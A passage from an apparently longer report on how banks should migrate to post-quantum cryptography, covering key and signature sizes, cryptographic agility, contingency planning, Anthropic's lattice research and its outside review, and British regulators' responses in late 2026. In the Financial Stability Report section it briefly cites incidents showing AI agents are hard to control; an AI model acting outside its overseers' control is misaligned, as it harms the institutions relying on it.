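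NIST's standard FIPS 203 defines ML-KEM, a post-quantum method for agreeing on keys, and FIPS 204 defines ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature scheme. The table compares them with typical elliptic-curve equivalents, using the middle of ML-KEM's three strengths and the lowest of ML-DSA's. The table omits names, dates and other text in the certificates, which stay the same.

| Part of the login | Elliptic-curve, bytes | Post-quantum, bytes |
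|---|---|---|
| Phone's message for agreeing the key | 32 | 1,184 |
| Server's reply | 32 | 1,088 |
| Two public keys in the certificates | 2 × 32 = 64 | 2 × 1,312 = 2,624 |
| Three signatures | 3 × 64 = 192 | 3 × 2,420 = 7,260 |
| Total | 320 | 12,156 |

The new login is 38 times as large, and most of the increase comes from signatures. The increase is smaller if the old login used RSA, because a common RSA key or signature already takes 256 bytes. A hybrid key agreement adds only 64 bytes to the post-quantum total, so size is a weak reason to avoid it. If the app also keeps a signing key on the phone to prove that the device belongs to the customer, that adds another 2,420-byte signature. AES encrypts the password in transit and needs at most a longer key.

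Twelve kilobytes is less data than a small photograph, and a customer with a decent connection would not notice it. But networks split data into packets of about 1,500 bytes, and the phone's opening message, which used to fit into one packet, will now often need two. Some older network equipment does not properly handle an opening message split this way.

CIRG recommends the highest security level that each application can support. The strongest setting would raise the total to about 22 kilobytes. It would also add a short delay to each login, because a server usually sends 14 or 15 kilobytes and then waits for the phone to confirm that they have arrived.

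Cards have far less room. A chip card and a shop terminal commonly exchange data in messages of up to 256 bytes, so one ML-DSA signature would take ten messages to send while the customer waits. Auer and colleagues single out payment terminals as a difficult case because they have little computing power and must respond quickly. FN-DSA, which NIST also chose, produces signatures of only 666 bytes, but it relies on a kind of arithmetic that is hard to program securely and needs special hardware to run fast.

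Some old equipment cannot switch to post-quantum encryption. TLS, the protocol that protects connections to websites and apps, supports post-quantum algorithms only in its newest version, 1.3. Any system that still uses version 1.2 needs that upgrade first, but if its supplier has closed, there may be no upgrade to install.

### Replacing certificates and hardware, and agreeing dates

A bank cannot simply replace its certificates one at a time, because each depends on the signature of an issuer above it. The certificate at the top of the chain may last for decades, and every device that trusts it has to keep supporting its signature algorithm. The bank can put an old and a new public key in the same certificate, or it can set up a second chain that uses only post-quantum signatures. Barker and colleagues see a significant advantage in separate chains, despite the extra work of checking two.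 Once the bank no longer needs the old chain, it only has to stop issuing certificates from it.

A bank keeps its most valuable secret keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant machines that sign and decrypt internally so that a key never leaves except as a secure backup to another module. Some modules can receive new algorithms through a software update, but others have the old algorithms built into their chips, and the bank has to buy replacements. If a program is so old that altering it is risky, the bank can put a separate machine called a crypto gateway in front of it. The gateway applies modern encryption to data passing in and out without changing the program.

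A bank with enough money can do all this itself, but it does not control the dates, because if it drops RSA before its partners are ready, it can no longer exchange payments with them. Auer and colleagues therefore want everyone who uses a shared system to approve the cut-off date, or else to keep a way of supporting those who miss it. FS-ISAC warns that slower institutions can delay the rest, and that banks' investment budgets may run for several years at a time.

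Differing national timetables make agreement harder. FS-ISAC complained that under the British guidance banks would start migrating critical systems only after 2028, leaving two years to meet Australia's 2030 requirement. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's (2026) roadmap is meant to encourage a coordinated approach, but it is not binding. Shared networks may do more to make banks migrate, because a bank cannot send an international payment through a network that rejects its signature. Meghji (2026), in *Is the U.S. Banking System Ready for a Post-Quantum Future?*, argues that Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, and foreign supervisors are setting the hardest deadline for American banks.

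Suppliers have their own schedules, so the bank writes post-quantum requirements into its contracts and asks for delivery dates. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, backed a faster move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). That should help banks that rent computing from them, but it doesn't help with cash machines from smaller manufacturers.

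### Retiring the old algorithms

Installing the new algorithm does not protect a bank that still accepts the old one. Administrators are reluctant to switch off an old algorithm because some customers or partners may be unable to connect, and administrators get little credit for preventing a break-in. Researchers showed in 2005 that SHA-1, a method for making the short fingerprints that signatures rely on, was weaker than intended, but NIST does not plan to retire it completely until the end of 2030.

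FS-ISAC advises banks to publish a schedule for withdrawing each old algorithm, so that everyone who connects to them knows when to be ready. A bank can withdraw an algorithm in stages. For example, it might stop its systems from encrypting new data with the algorithm but still let them decrypt old files. It then audits its systems for hidden uses before removing the algorithm permanently. When keys and certificates that use the algorithm expire, the bank can refuse to renew them.

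### What cryptographic agility requires

Cryptographic agility is the ability to replace an encryption algorithm without redesigning the system that uses it. A bank could migrate to post-quantum algorithms without this ability by hard-coding them into its programs, as it did the old ones, but it would then have to repeat the work the next time it changed algorithms.

To be agile, a program must call a separate software library to sign or encrypt data instead of containing its own encryption code. The library picks the algorithm according to a policy that the bank's security staff control, so they can switch algorithms in every program that uses the library by changing the policy. The programs must also leave room for larger keys and signatures. If a programmer reserved 64 bytes for a signature because signatures had always been that size, switching to an algorithm with longer signatures will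 crash the program. Barker and colleagues advise designers to plan for significant growth in the size of both keys and signatures.

FS-ISAC measures agility on a scale from 0 to 4. At level 1, a bank has documented its algorithms and can update a system or return it to its previous state. At level 3, it tests its ability to switch algorithms and can complete a migration in a reasonable time. At level 4, changes happen automatically and take effect almost at once. The middle of the scale matters most for a bank worried about the sudden discovery of a weakness in its encryption, because a bank that hasn't tested its ability to switch may find that it can't.

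How much agility a bank needs depends on how often algorithms will fail. FS-ISAC predicted in 2024 that the gaps between algorithm changes would shrink from decades to years or even months. Barker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that algorithms rarely fail without warning, because faster computers and published research usually give notice. The historical record supports them, but it reflects the work of human researchers, most of whom publish. It may be a poor guide if AI models find weaknesses faster and their owners keep the results private.

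### What a contingency plan adds

Banks plan a migration on the assumption that the old encryption will last until they have replaced it. A contingency plan covers what to do if it fails sooner, or if the replacement fails. On 1 December the head of Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority urged banks and insurers to prepare for weaknesses in their cryptography, according to Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026).

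The plan needs a fallback algorithm from a different mathematical family. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rest on lattices, so one discovery could weaken both. NIST has already standardised a signature algorithm that does not use lattices, SLH-DSA. Its smallest signatures take 7,856 bytes, more than three times the size of those in the login above, so switching to it would slow logins but keep them working.

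There was no finished equivalent for agreeing on keys. Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) reported that the standard for HQC, NIST's chosen backup, was still incomplete in early December. Until it is ready, a bank can use a hybrid that keeps an elliptic-curve method alongside the lattice method, which would still help if only the lattice method failed. For its most important connections, it can also exchange secret keys in advance, by courier if necessary, and do without public-key cryptography. This is practical between a bank and its central bank but not for millions of customers.

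The bank must also be able to replace its certificates in an emergency. Normally, if someone steals a key, the issuer revokes the certificate and sends a new one. But if the signature algorithm itself fails, the bank can no longer trust any certificate that uses it, or the signed notices that revoke those certificates. The bank therefore needs a second issuer that uses the fallback algorithm. Customers' phones must already trust that issuer before the failure, because the bank cannot safely send them a new list of trusted issuers under a signature that attackers can forge.

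A bank must also decide which services to suspend and on what evidence. Barker and colleagues write that, in the worst case, administrators may switch off a vulnerable algorithm before most of their partners have the new one, and lose contact with those without it. A bank might stop transfers to new recipients, where a forged login does the most damage, but keep card payments that are approved using a code made with a single shared key.

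Deciding how much evidence should trigger a suspension is harder. A bank that waits for a public demonstration may not suspend its services until after a theft, but acting on November's rumour about factoring would have locked customers out without confirmed evidence. Executives are likely to choose better if they agree beforehand whose warnings to act on and who can order a suspension overnight.

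### The costs and limits of agility

Every additional algorithm adds code, and with it more mistakes. Auer and colleagues' list of drawbacks includes more hardware and software, extra staff training and more complicated connections with partners. If a bank moves all its encryption into one library, a single error there can affect every program in the bank.

Supporting several algorithms creates a weakness, because two computers must first negotiate which one to use. In a downgrade attack, someone interferes with that negotiation so that both computers settle on an old, weak algorithm even though both support a strong one. Designers can prevent this by protecting the integrity of the negotiation, but that protection also relies on an algorithm, and Barker and colleagues warn that a flaw in it can let the attacker influence all the other choices. A system is completely protected against a downgrade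 to RSA only if it no longer accepts RSA.

Barker and colleagues advise removing options that nobody uses, because each one gives attackers another place to look. This conflicts with contingency planning, since a fallback algorithm goes unused until it is needed. A bank can reduce the conflict by installing the fallback but leaving it switched off, except for a rehearsal once or twice a year to check that it still works. Even then, agility cannot alter a chip that performs only one algorithm or protect data that someone copied before the bank changed algorithms.

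## Anthropic's research on post-quantum encryption and its outside review

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Regulators want banks to replace RSA and elliptic curves with these algorithms, so a serious flaw in them would undermine a migration that most banks have barely begun. One paper presents a new theoretical attack that would need a large quantum computer. The attack has no practical effect on any system in use, but Anthropic said it lowered the company's long-term confidence in the kind of lattice the standards use.

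### Who saw the papers first

According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, two weeks before publication. Several of the recipients belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers whose existence became public on 29 November. CIRG advises on how to disclose a break in encryption, tell the people affected, and plan for the next break. Its members, who serve in a personal capacity, include Dan Boneh of Stanford, Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins, Nadia Heninger of the University of California San Diego, Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT and Phong Nguyen of Inria.

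The public first heard of the group from Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, so people wondered whose group it was. Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that Weis replied that it was independent and "not an Anthropic group". No member lists Anthropic as an affiliation. But at launch, the group's website did not explain how it chose what to review or whether it had any formal authority. Anthropic had also decided which cryptographers saw the drafts.

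Some members also have a professional stake in the answer. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research helped design both ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and Chris Peikert of the University of Michigan helped design a rival lattice scheme. A competent panel would be hard to assemble without such people, since few others know the mathematics well enough. The group strongly recommends standardising alternatives to the existing standards, so its advice doesn't look like an attempt to protect them.

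### What the results mean

Some lattice schemes use structured lattices, which have an extra algebraic pattern that keeps keys short and calculations fast. Others use unstructured lattices, which lack the pattern and need much longer keys but may give an attacker less to exploit. NIST chose structured lattices for ML-KEM and ML-DSA because they are efficient. The new attack applies only to structured lattices. Anthropic reported no improved attack on unstructured ones, and no better way to attack either kind with an ordinary computer. The other three papers strengthen the case for lattice cryptography, particularly the unstructured kind.

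Anthropic produced the research with unreleased Claude models. It said the results "do not have practical, real-world consequences for today's security systems", as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. It still counted ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms available.

CIRG published its first statement the same day and agreed that the attack was far from practical. Against the standards as they are, it needs vastly more computation than previously known attacks, which are already far too slow to be practical. The group used AI models to help estimate how much computation the attack would need. It concluded that even 2 to the power of 1,000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the weakest version of either standard. A computer that had performed a billion billion operations every second since the Big Bang would have reached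 a total with only 36 digits.

The result matters to specialists because they had assumed that enlarging a structured lattice would make a quantum attack much harder. According to CIRG, one way of enlarging it adds far less protection than they had expected. ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach their higher security levels in a different way, so the result doesn't contradict the group's advice to choose the highest level each application can support.

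The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached much the same conclusion on 1 December. It said the resources required were "far beyond the capabilities of any realistic future computer", according to Woollacott (2026) in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. The NCSC therefore did not change its migration timetable. However, Business Quarter reported that British financial regulators raised concerns about the research in Parliament that day. NIST also remained confident in its standards, according to Soghoian (2026) in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*.

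These assessments agree about the attack as published but cover its possible development in less detail. CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect improvements in the near future and leaves open whether any of them will reduce the computation needed to break a real system. An improvement would have to be enormous to matter, but cryptographers can't rule one out based on how much computation the first version needs. CIRG also mentions separate recent work that uses OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in a theoretical attack on structured lattices with ordinary computers.

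Some specialists had doubts about the extra pattern well before November. The designers of ML-KEM had written that the best known attacks made no use of it, and they estimated the algorithm's strength on that basis. In June the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein criticised the standard's supporters on his cr.yp.to blog (2026) for focusing on only one part of what an attacker could target. The November paper strengthens that concern, since CIRG attributes the theoretical gain to the same kind of pattern. It doesn't show that NIST chose badly, because a algorithm that is too slow for its users to adopt would not protect them.

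### Whether the alarm was needless

Rumours about the papers circulated for two weeks before they appeared. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) described false claims on social media that somebody had broken RSA. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi posted about having seen a "very significant" result, but added that it did not concern RSA.

Walsh (2026) complained in *Anthropic's AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn't break anything* that security staff had put aside other work to investigate the rumours and answer questions from journalists, partners and customers. Walsh also accused employees of Anthropic and OpenAI of knowingly causing such damage with ominous, vague statements. According to Matishak and Martin, other specialists objected that useful quantum computers were still years away and that RSA was unaffected.

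The complaint about wasted time is fair, but the accusation about motives is harder to support. The announcement played down the danger, and many of the wildest claims came from people outside the company. Weis had also denied meaning to tease, writing that the post about CIRG was neither an announcement nor an "intentional vague post".

Anthropic did not answer CyberScoop's questions about the rumours on the weekend before publication. A statement that its forthcoming papers did not concern RSA and threatened no working system might have spared many people trouble. The company may have stayed silent longer than it planned. Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, said that Anthropic had postponed publication twice, according to Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026).

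On 3 December, two days after Walsh's article, the NCSC confirmed that there was also a valid new discovery about algorithms in current use. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called this discovery "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice research. It was more serious than the lattice papers, which had not justified the panic over them.

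### Why banks should still migrate, and to what

A bank that has not started its migration might see the papers as a reason to wait for better algorithms. CIRG advises against this because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. Published estimates for breaking a common RSA key are in the billions of quantum operations, a number with about ten digits, compared with a number of more than 302 digits for the weakest lattice standard. A bank that waits would still be using algorithms that are certain to fail if somebody builds a large quantum computer, in order to avoid new ones that might fail.

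Banks that already use the new algorithms have no reason to remove them either. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, a guide from the security company Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026) told them to do nothing for now. A mistake made while replacing keys or algorithms in a hurry is more likely to expose data than the attack is. Ryan expected experts to need weeks or months to work out what the results mean for the standards.

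Any later change would be more disruptive for ML-KEM than for ML-DSA. Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage already use or support ML-KEM, and it protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. Few systems have adopted ML-DSA. Most banks can therefore still choose a signature scheme, and the case for one based on different mathematics is strongest where they can't replace it later, as with a cash machine whose start-up code contains a fixed key.

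The November result was the second warning about lattice-based cryptography in five months. The first was the weakness in HAWK, which Anthropic described in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). HAWK was a candidate, whereas ML-KEM and ML-DSA are finished standards, and the November result is much further from a usable attack than the HAWK weakness. But both cases are reasons to plan for replacing algorithms from the start. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concluded that agility, the ability to switch algorithms, was a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one algorithm. After an earlier scare about lattices, David Joseph, who works on quantum security products, had similarly advised planning for an algorithm's obsolescence before deploying it.

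Agility is of limited use without an alternative to switch to. FN-DSA, another signature scheme that NIST chose, doesn't help because it also uses structured lattices. The table lists the main options that don't use them. For key agreement, the sizes shown are the total for both messages at a middle security level. ML-KEM needs about 2.3 kilobytes at that level.

| Algorithm | Use | Mathematics | Status in early December 2026 | Main drawback |
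|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLH-DSA | Signatures | Hash functions, which make the short fingerprints used in signing | NIST standard since 2024 | Large signatures and slow signing |
| LMS and XMSS | Signatures, mainly on software updates | Hash functions | NIST-approved since 2020 | The signer must never use the same one-time key twice |
| Eight remaining candidates | Signatures | Several families, none of them lattices | Under evaluation by NIST | No finished standard |
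| HQC | Agreeing keys | Error-correcting codes | NIST's chosen backup, with the standard incomplete | About 13 kilobytes |
| Classic McEliece | Agreeing keys | Error-correcting codes | No NIST standard, but Germany's security agency accepts it | About 524 kilobytes |
| FrodoKEM | Agreeing keys | Unstructured lattices | No NIST standard, but Germany's security agency accepts it | About 31 kilobytes |

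The outlook is better for signatures. Hash functions have had decades of scrutiny, and every practical signature scheme already depends on one, so the hash-based scheme SLH-DSA adds little new risk. Its signatures are large, but a manufacturer that signs a software update a few times a year can easily tolerate that. NIST is also evaluating newer signature schemes. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK was the only lattice scheme among the nine that NIST advanced in May, so its withdrawal left eight from other families.

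ML-KEM is the only finished NIST standard that banks can use for agreeing keys. Classic McEliece is based on a 1978 design and has an excellent record, but it requires sending half a megabyte before a customer can log in, which is a lot. FrodoKEM is more manageable, and Anthropic's other three papers count in its favour, but it is still a lattice scheme, so a broader discovery about lattices could affect it too. CIRG wants NIST and other standards bodies to prioritise more varied designs, even if they are less efficient. NIST earlier favoured speed and small keys, which was sensible when most specialists thought structured lattices were about as hard to attack as unstructured ones.

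### What the review achieved

The review's main achievement was speed. A qualified outside judgement appeared on the same day as the papers, and the NCSC had published its own view by the next day. In a comparable case in April 2024, Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted a paper that claimed a fast quantum attack on lattice problems, and cryptographers worried about it for eight days before two of them separately found an error. Anthropic's proofs also came with Lean versions, which make a hidden error of that kind much less likely.

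Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone must still confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's English text. Anthropic said that only AI models had made that comparison. Checking the proofs also could not establish that no better attack exists, which would matter most to a bank choosing an algorithm for the next fifteen years. CIRG called its statement an initial assessment.

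The two weeks of confidential review also led to speculation, because enough people knew about the papers for hints to spread while nobody outside could read them. A shorter review might have reduced the speculation but weakened the assessment. Publishing a brief notice at the start, giving the likely severity and a release date, would probably have been better than either, at least for a result that posed no immediate danger.

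The arrangement was voluntary and covered only the work Anthropic chose to share. CIRG asked AI companies to also disclose their failed attacks, including which systems resisted and how much effort went into each attempt. That information would be valuable to banks because HQC is a safer fallback if a capable model has spent months attacking it without success than if nobody has tried. A bank cannot tell which is the case unless the company discloses it.

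## The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the National Cyber Security Centre

British financial regulators pressed banks to replace their encryption faster in late November and early December 2026, while the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) left the national timetable unchanged. The Bank of England is responsible for the stability of the whole financial system. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank, supervises individual banks and insurers and can punish them. The NCSC, which wrote the timetable, is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. It therefore sees secret material that the regulators may not see, but it has no power over banks.

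### Draft guidance on cyber attacks

In mid-November the Bank, the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which protects consumers, published draft guidance on cyber resilience in response to a rise in ordinary attacks. The FCA had received more reports of cyber incidents in October than in any other month in a year and a half, according to *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* (Shepherd, 2026). The draft is mainly for banks, building societies and insurers, and would make boards responsible for cyber security. The regulators advised payment companies, electronic money firms and investment exchanges to follow it too.

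The regulators cited AI's effect on cyber threats and the possible future role of quantum computing, so the guidance concerns encryption at least indirectly. But they presented it as an explanation of how existing rules apply to cyber security. It adds no new rules, so it does not change whether a bank may use RSA.

Katharine Braddick, the PRA's chief executive and a deputy governor of the Bank, said regulators needed confidence that firms could "detect, contain and recover quickly from incidents". That is the right test for most attacks, but a failure of encryption would be harder to detect and recover from. A bank may not detect a forged signature, because the signature passes its checks, and restoring its systems from a backup also restores the broken algorithm.

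### The Financial Stability Report of 26 November

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for risks to the whole financial system and publishes its findings twice a year. In the November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the committee wrote that AI had continued to improve since July, notably AI agents and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It added that recent incidents had shown how hard agents are to control. It said these developments were making cyber and operational risks "a more prominent threat to financial stability".

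This warning concerns what AI agents can do to computer systems, and the committee did not link it to mathematical discoveries. The report came out six days after the announcement of the Riemann hypothesis proof and one day after Aaronson's post about unpublished results. The committee had probably settled most of the report's text before either event.

In the same report, the Bank did list the move to new encryption among several large investments that financial firms have to make, according to Business Quarter's *Bank presses lenders to accelerate encryption upgrades* (2026). The others include AI itself, tokenisation (recording the ownership of assets as digital tokens) and keeping critical services running through severe disruption. A bank's technology department therefore has to compete for encryption funding with projects that may bring in revenue.

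Business Quarter also reported that the Financial Policy Committee had already indicated that systemically important institutions should try to move faster than the national timetable. These are firms whose failure or long outage would damage the rest of the financial system.

The committee also warns in its summary that firms' shared reliance on the same technologies and suppliers can make a disruption worse. This applies to encryption more than to almost anything else banks use, since nearly all banks rely on RSA or elliptic curves. When too many banks depend on one supplier, a supervisor can encourage some of them to use another, but a bank can't switch algorithms on its own because its partners have to support the replacement.

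More capital wouldn't help much either. Capital absorbs losses, but it doesn't help a bank identify genuine payment instructions. If banks stopped trusting the signatures on contracts and transactions, they might refuse each other's instructions, and even customers of banks that hadn't been attacked would be unable to pay their bills. This is the main reason for a central bank to take an interest in encryption rather than leave it to each bank's security staff.

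### The industry roundtable

On 30 November, the trade publication Risk.net reported that the Bank of England had already urged firms at an industry roundtable to act quickly on "cryptography vulnerability" (Clancy (2026), in *Bank of England warns UK firms to act now on quantum security*).

The article appeared early that morning, Anthropic published its lattice papers late that day, and the US National Security Agency issued its warning two days later. The Bank's demand for speed came before both the papers and the warning, which suggests that British regulators were not simply reacting to the December news. Officials might have heard about the lattice research privately, since Anthropic had sent drafts to the US government on 16 November, but there is no public evidence that the Bank had seen them. The headline refers to quantum security, and the Bank was already preparing for quantum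 threats.

### Braddick's evidence and the NCSC's decision on 1 December

Braddick appeared the next day before the Treasury Committee, the members of Parliament who question financial regulators. She said regulators were concerned about how recent developments in cryptographic research might affect financial institutions, Business Quarter reported. She urged British banks and insurers to draw up contingency plans.

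That was a different request from the Bank's. Replacing encryption algorithms and planning which services to suspend if RSA failed next month are separate tasks, and a bank can do either without the other.

Braddick's request was also less strict than the ECB's July letter, which set a date for submitting action plans. Business Quarter's account of Braddick's evidence includes no deadline or indication that the PRA would collect the plans. A bank might reasonably conclude that it had some time, although it would be unwise to have no progress to report at its next meeting with its supervisor.

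On the same day, the NCSC decided to keep its timetable, having concluded that Anthropic's papers posed no practical threat to the new standards. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to keep preparing to migrate by the recommended dates. He also wanted them to include the necessary investment in their business plans and get a clear view of their "data, assets, and suppliers", according to Woollacott. This work would also bring wider security benefits, since an inventory helps with ordinary software flaws. That is a useful argument for a bank whose directors doubt that anyone will build a large quantum computer.

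Within a few hours, one public body had urged banks to prepare for a failure of encryption and another had told them that their migration plans could stand. The two messages were compatible because they addressed separate questions. The NCSC had assessed whether one piece of research made the new algorithms unsafe to adopt, and found that it did not. Braddick was concerned with what a bank would do if a cryptographic system it relied on turned out to be weak. A bank needs a plan for that even if the chance is small, just as it needs one for a fire at its data centre.

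Braddick made her comments after the lattice papers were published, but those papers alone were a weak reason for new contingency plans. The NCSC gave a much stronger reason on 3 December, when it confirmed a separate discovery affecting algorithms already in use. It is not publicly known whether Braddick had been told about that discovery when she gave evidence.

### The first meeting of the Systemic Resilience Council

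Braddick also told the committee that a new body, the Systemic Resilience Council, would meet for the first time on 2 December. The Bank had outlined its plans for the council in the Financial Stability Report. The council brings together regulators and senior people from financial institutions and the companies that run financial infrastructure, and is meant to help them agree on priorities for the whole sector. Encryption is a natural subject for the council, because a bank that upgrades its encryption early still has to exchange payments with banks that haven't.

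At the meeting, the Bank told lenders they needed to adopt post-quantum cryptography as soon as possible. The only public source for this is a Reuters report, which PYMNTS dates to 4 December. Reuters relied on two unnamed people who, according to Business Quarter, had been briefed on the discussions, so perhaps neither attended. *Bank of England urges lenders to upgrade quantum security without delay* (2026), an article in the Pakistani newspaper The News International, covers the same story. All three outlets repeat Reuters, so none of them independently confirms its report.

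It is still fairly good evidence, because the message is close to what Risk.net had reported from the roundtable and fits the Financial Policy Committee's view that the most important firms should go faster than others. It is less clear what "as soon as possible" requires. It could mean that a bank should hire more staff and finish a year early, or that it should stop other projects. No published account includes a date, a list of the lenders present or a consequence for those that fall behind.

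The News International reported that the migration was expected to include retail and wholesale lenders, the infrastructure of financial markets (the systems that settle payments and trades) and essential suppliers such as cloud companies. Including suppliers is important because pressing banks to move faster achieves little if they are waiting for a supplier to upgrade. Business Quarter pointed out that when several institutions rely on the same provider, its ability to upgrade affects all of them.

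The Bank had planned the council in November, and Braddick had announced the date of the meeting a day before the US National Security Agency published its warning. The warning came out on the day of the meeting and at most affected what the Bank told the lenders there.

### What the NCSC added on 2 and 3 December

The NCSC responded to the American warning the same day with a statement from its chief executive, Richard Horne, calling for "urgent action in line with NCSC timelines". Those timelines extend up to nine years ahead. KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* (2026), a guide for IT departments, concluded that the NCSC had changed its tone but not its deadline.

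According to KBY Technologies, Horne's advice was for organisations with high-value data, critical systems or complex technical dependencies. Every large bank has all three. The immediate tasks Horne gave them were to adopt the NCSC's recommended post-quantum settings for TLS connections and to find out what their cloud providers were planning. Both are easier than replacing cash machines or the certificates inside a payment network. Horne also asked for "a measured approach".

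Martin reported that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse, who confirmed the discovery on 3 December, declined to name the algorithms affected or to say whether the threat involved quantum computers, and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the National Security Agency. The same day, the Prime Minister's office agreed with the American assessment that recent AI advances might present a serious risk to encryption but that the danger was neither imminent nor pervasive, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

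Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which would remain "the domain of national security", and thought that people generally need not worry about their bank accounts. The Bank could still have reason to press large lenders to prepare. A hostile government would be unlikely to target an ordinary customer's savings, but it would have more interest in the systems that settle payments for a whole country, and systemically important banks are connected to those systems.

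Whitehouse also said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically will get it without doing anything. This is good news for customers, but the figure doesn't measure banks' progress. It probably counts connections that use a post-quantum method for agreeing keys, since few systems have adopted post-quantum signatures. It also covers only internet traffic, while much of a bank's encryption is on internal systems and private links to other institutions.

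The NCSC published a blog post the same day, *Cryptographic agility* (2026), warning that cryptography was "developing more quickly than we are used to". According to KBY Technologies, the agency described the migration as at least two steps, introducing the new algorithms and later withdrawing the old ones, so a bank without agile systems would have to change its programs twice.

### An unchanged timetable and a demand for speed

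The NCSC and the Bank did not strictly contradict each other. The timetable sets the latest dates by which organisations should reach each stage, and a bank that finishes early still follows it. It covers every industry, including many organisations whose failure would inconvenience only their own customers, so it makes sense for a central bank to want more from a dozen banks on which everyone else depends.

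Whitehouse also suggested that some organisations saw the existing dates as more optional than the NCSC had intended. "These aren't optional," he said, and he rejected the argument that a large quantum computer "may never turn up" as an excuse for missing them. If many banks had been treating 2031 as an aspiration, persuading them to meet it would speed up the migration without changing the timetable.

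The dates themselves caused some confusion. The NCSC's middle milestone, for the highest-priority systems, is "by 2031". Business Quarter took this to mean the end of 2031, but Horne's statement gave the target as 1 January 2031, and Martin reported it as the end of 2030. A bank that had planned for the end of 2031 would therefore be a year behind. If the NCSC reads its first milestone in the same way, banks have until 1 January 2028 to find their vulnerable systems and write a plan. Many would find that tight, since it is only thirteen months from the start of December 2026.

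The two messages still conflict in practice. A head of security who asks for a larger budget can quote the Bank of England's demand for speed, and the finance director can reply that the bank is on schedule according to the government's own experts. Unless the Bank of England puts its demand in writing, the finance director will probably win many of these arguments, because he or she can cite a published document while the head of security has a newspaper report of a private meeting.

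The NCSC had reasons to keep its dates even after it learned of the new discovery. Earlier dates would not make suppliers' software ready any sooner, and hurried changes can cause failures. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system over a weekend, and many could not use their accounts properly for weeks. Replacing encryption affects even more systems, and a botched upgrade at a big bank is far more likely in any given year than a theft that uses a secret mathematical method of breaking encryption.

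Suddenly bringing the deadline forward, to 2028 for example, might also have revealed how serious the NCSC's classified information about the discovery was. The agency has not given this as a reason for keeping its dates, but it is possible. The unchanged timetable is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the NCSC might have kept the same dates in public while privately urging a few important organisations to move faster.

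Alternatively, the NCSC may not have had time to revise a nine-year plan. The American warning and Whitehouse's briefing were a day apart, and it is not publicly known when the agency first heard of the discovery. Keeping the timetable on 3 December may have been a considered judgement, or the agency may not have made a new one. Its decision two days earlier is easier to assess because anyone can read the lattice papers and see why they didn't justify new dates.

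The Bank could remove most of the conflict by publishing earlier dates for the banks it considers systemically important and keeping the national timetable for everyone else. Those banks could then plan around these dates, and the Bank could tell which of them were late. But dates set too early would force banks to rush, and the Bank would be guessing if it set dates without knowing the banks' inventories. It would be sensible to start by asking for complete inventories by a fixed date.

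### Rules, expectations and reports

Little of what British banks heard in these three weeks was a legal requirement. The table separates the binding rules from the rest.

| What banks heard | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Keep important services running through severe but plausible disruption | PRA and FCA rules, in full effect since March 2025 | Rule, which the regulators can enforce with fines |
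| Follow good practice on cyber resilience | Draft guidance from the Bank, PRA and FCA, November 2026 | Proposed explanation of existing rules |
| Go faster than the national timetable if systemically important | Financial Policy Committee, as Business Quarter reports it | Expectation, with no date |
| Make contingency plans for weak cryptography | Braddick's evidence to Parliament, 1 December | Expectation, stated in public |
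| Finish the highest-priority systems by 1 January 2031 | NCSC timetable, repeated on 2 December | Guidance from an agency that cannot fine banks |
| Adopt post-quantum cryptography as soon as possible | Systemic Resilience Council, 2 December | Known only from Reuters' two unnamed sources |

Business Quarter reported that, as of 5 December, there was no new timetable or revised legal deadline. The Financial Policy Committee could not have imposed one by itself. It can give the PRA and FCA binding directions on certain matters, such as some capital requirements, but on most others it makes recommendations. The regulators must carry these out or explain publicly why they have not.

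An expectation from a bank's own supervisor is still more than a suggestion. Banks meet the PRA regularly and need its approval for senior appointments, so most will want to show progress on anything its chief executive has raised in Parliament. Suppliers and smaller firms that rarely deal with the PRA are under less pressure.

### What regulators can do if a bank does nothing

A British regulator would have difficulty punishing a bank simply for using RSA in December 2026, since almost every bank did. It would have a better case against a bank that had made no preparations, because the PRA requires every bank to have effective systems for managing its risks, and by then a bank could not easily claim to be unaware of the risk to its encryption.

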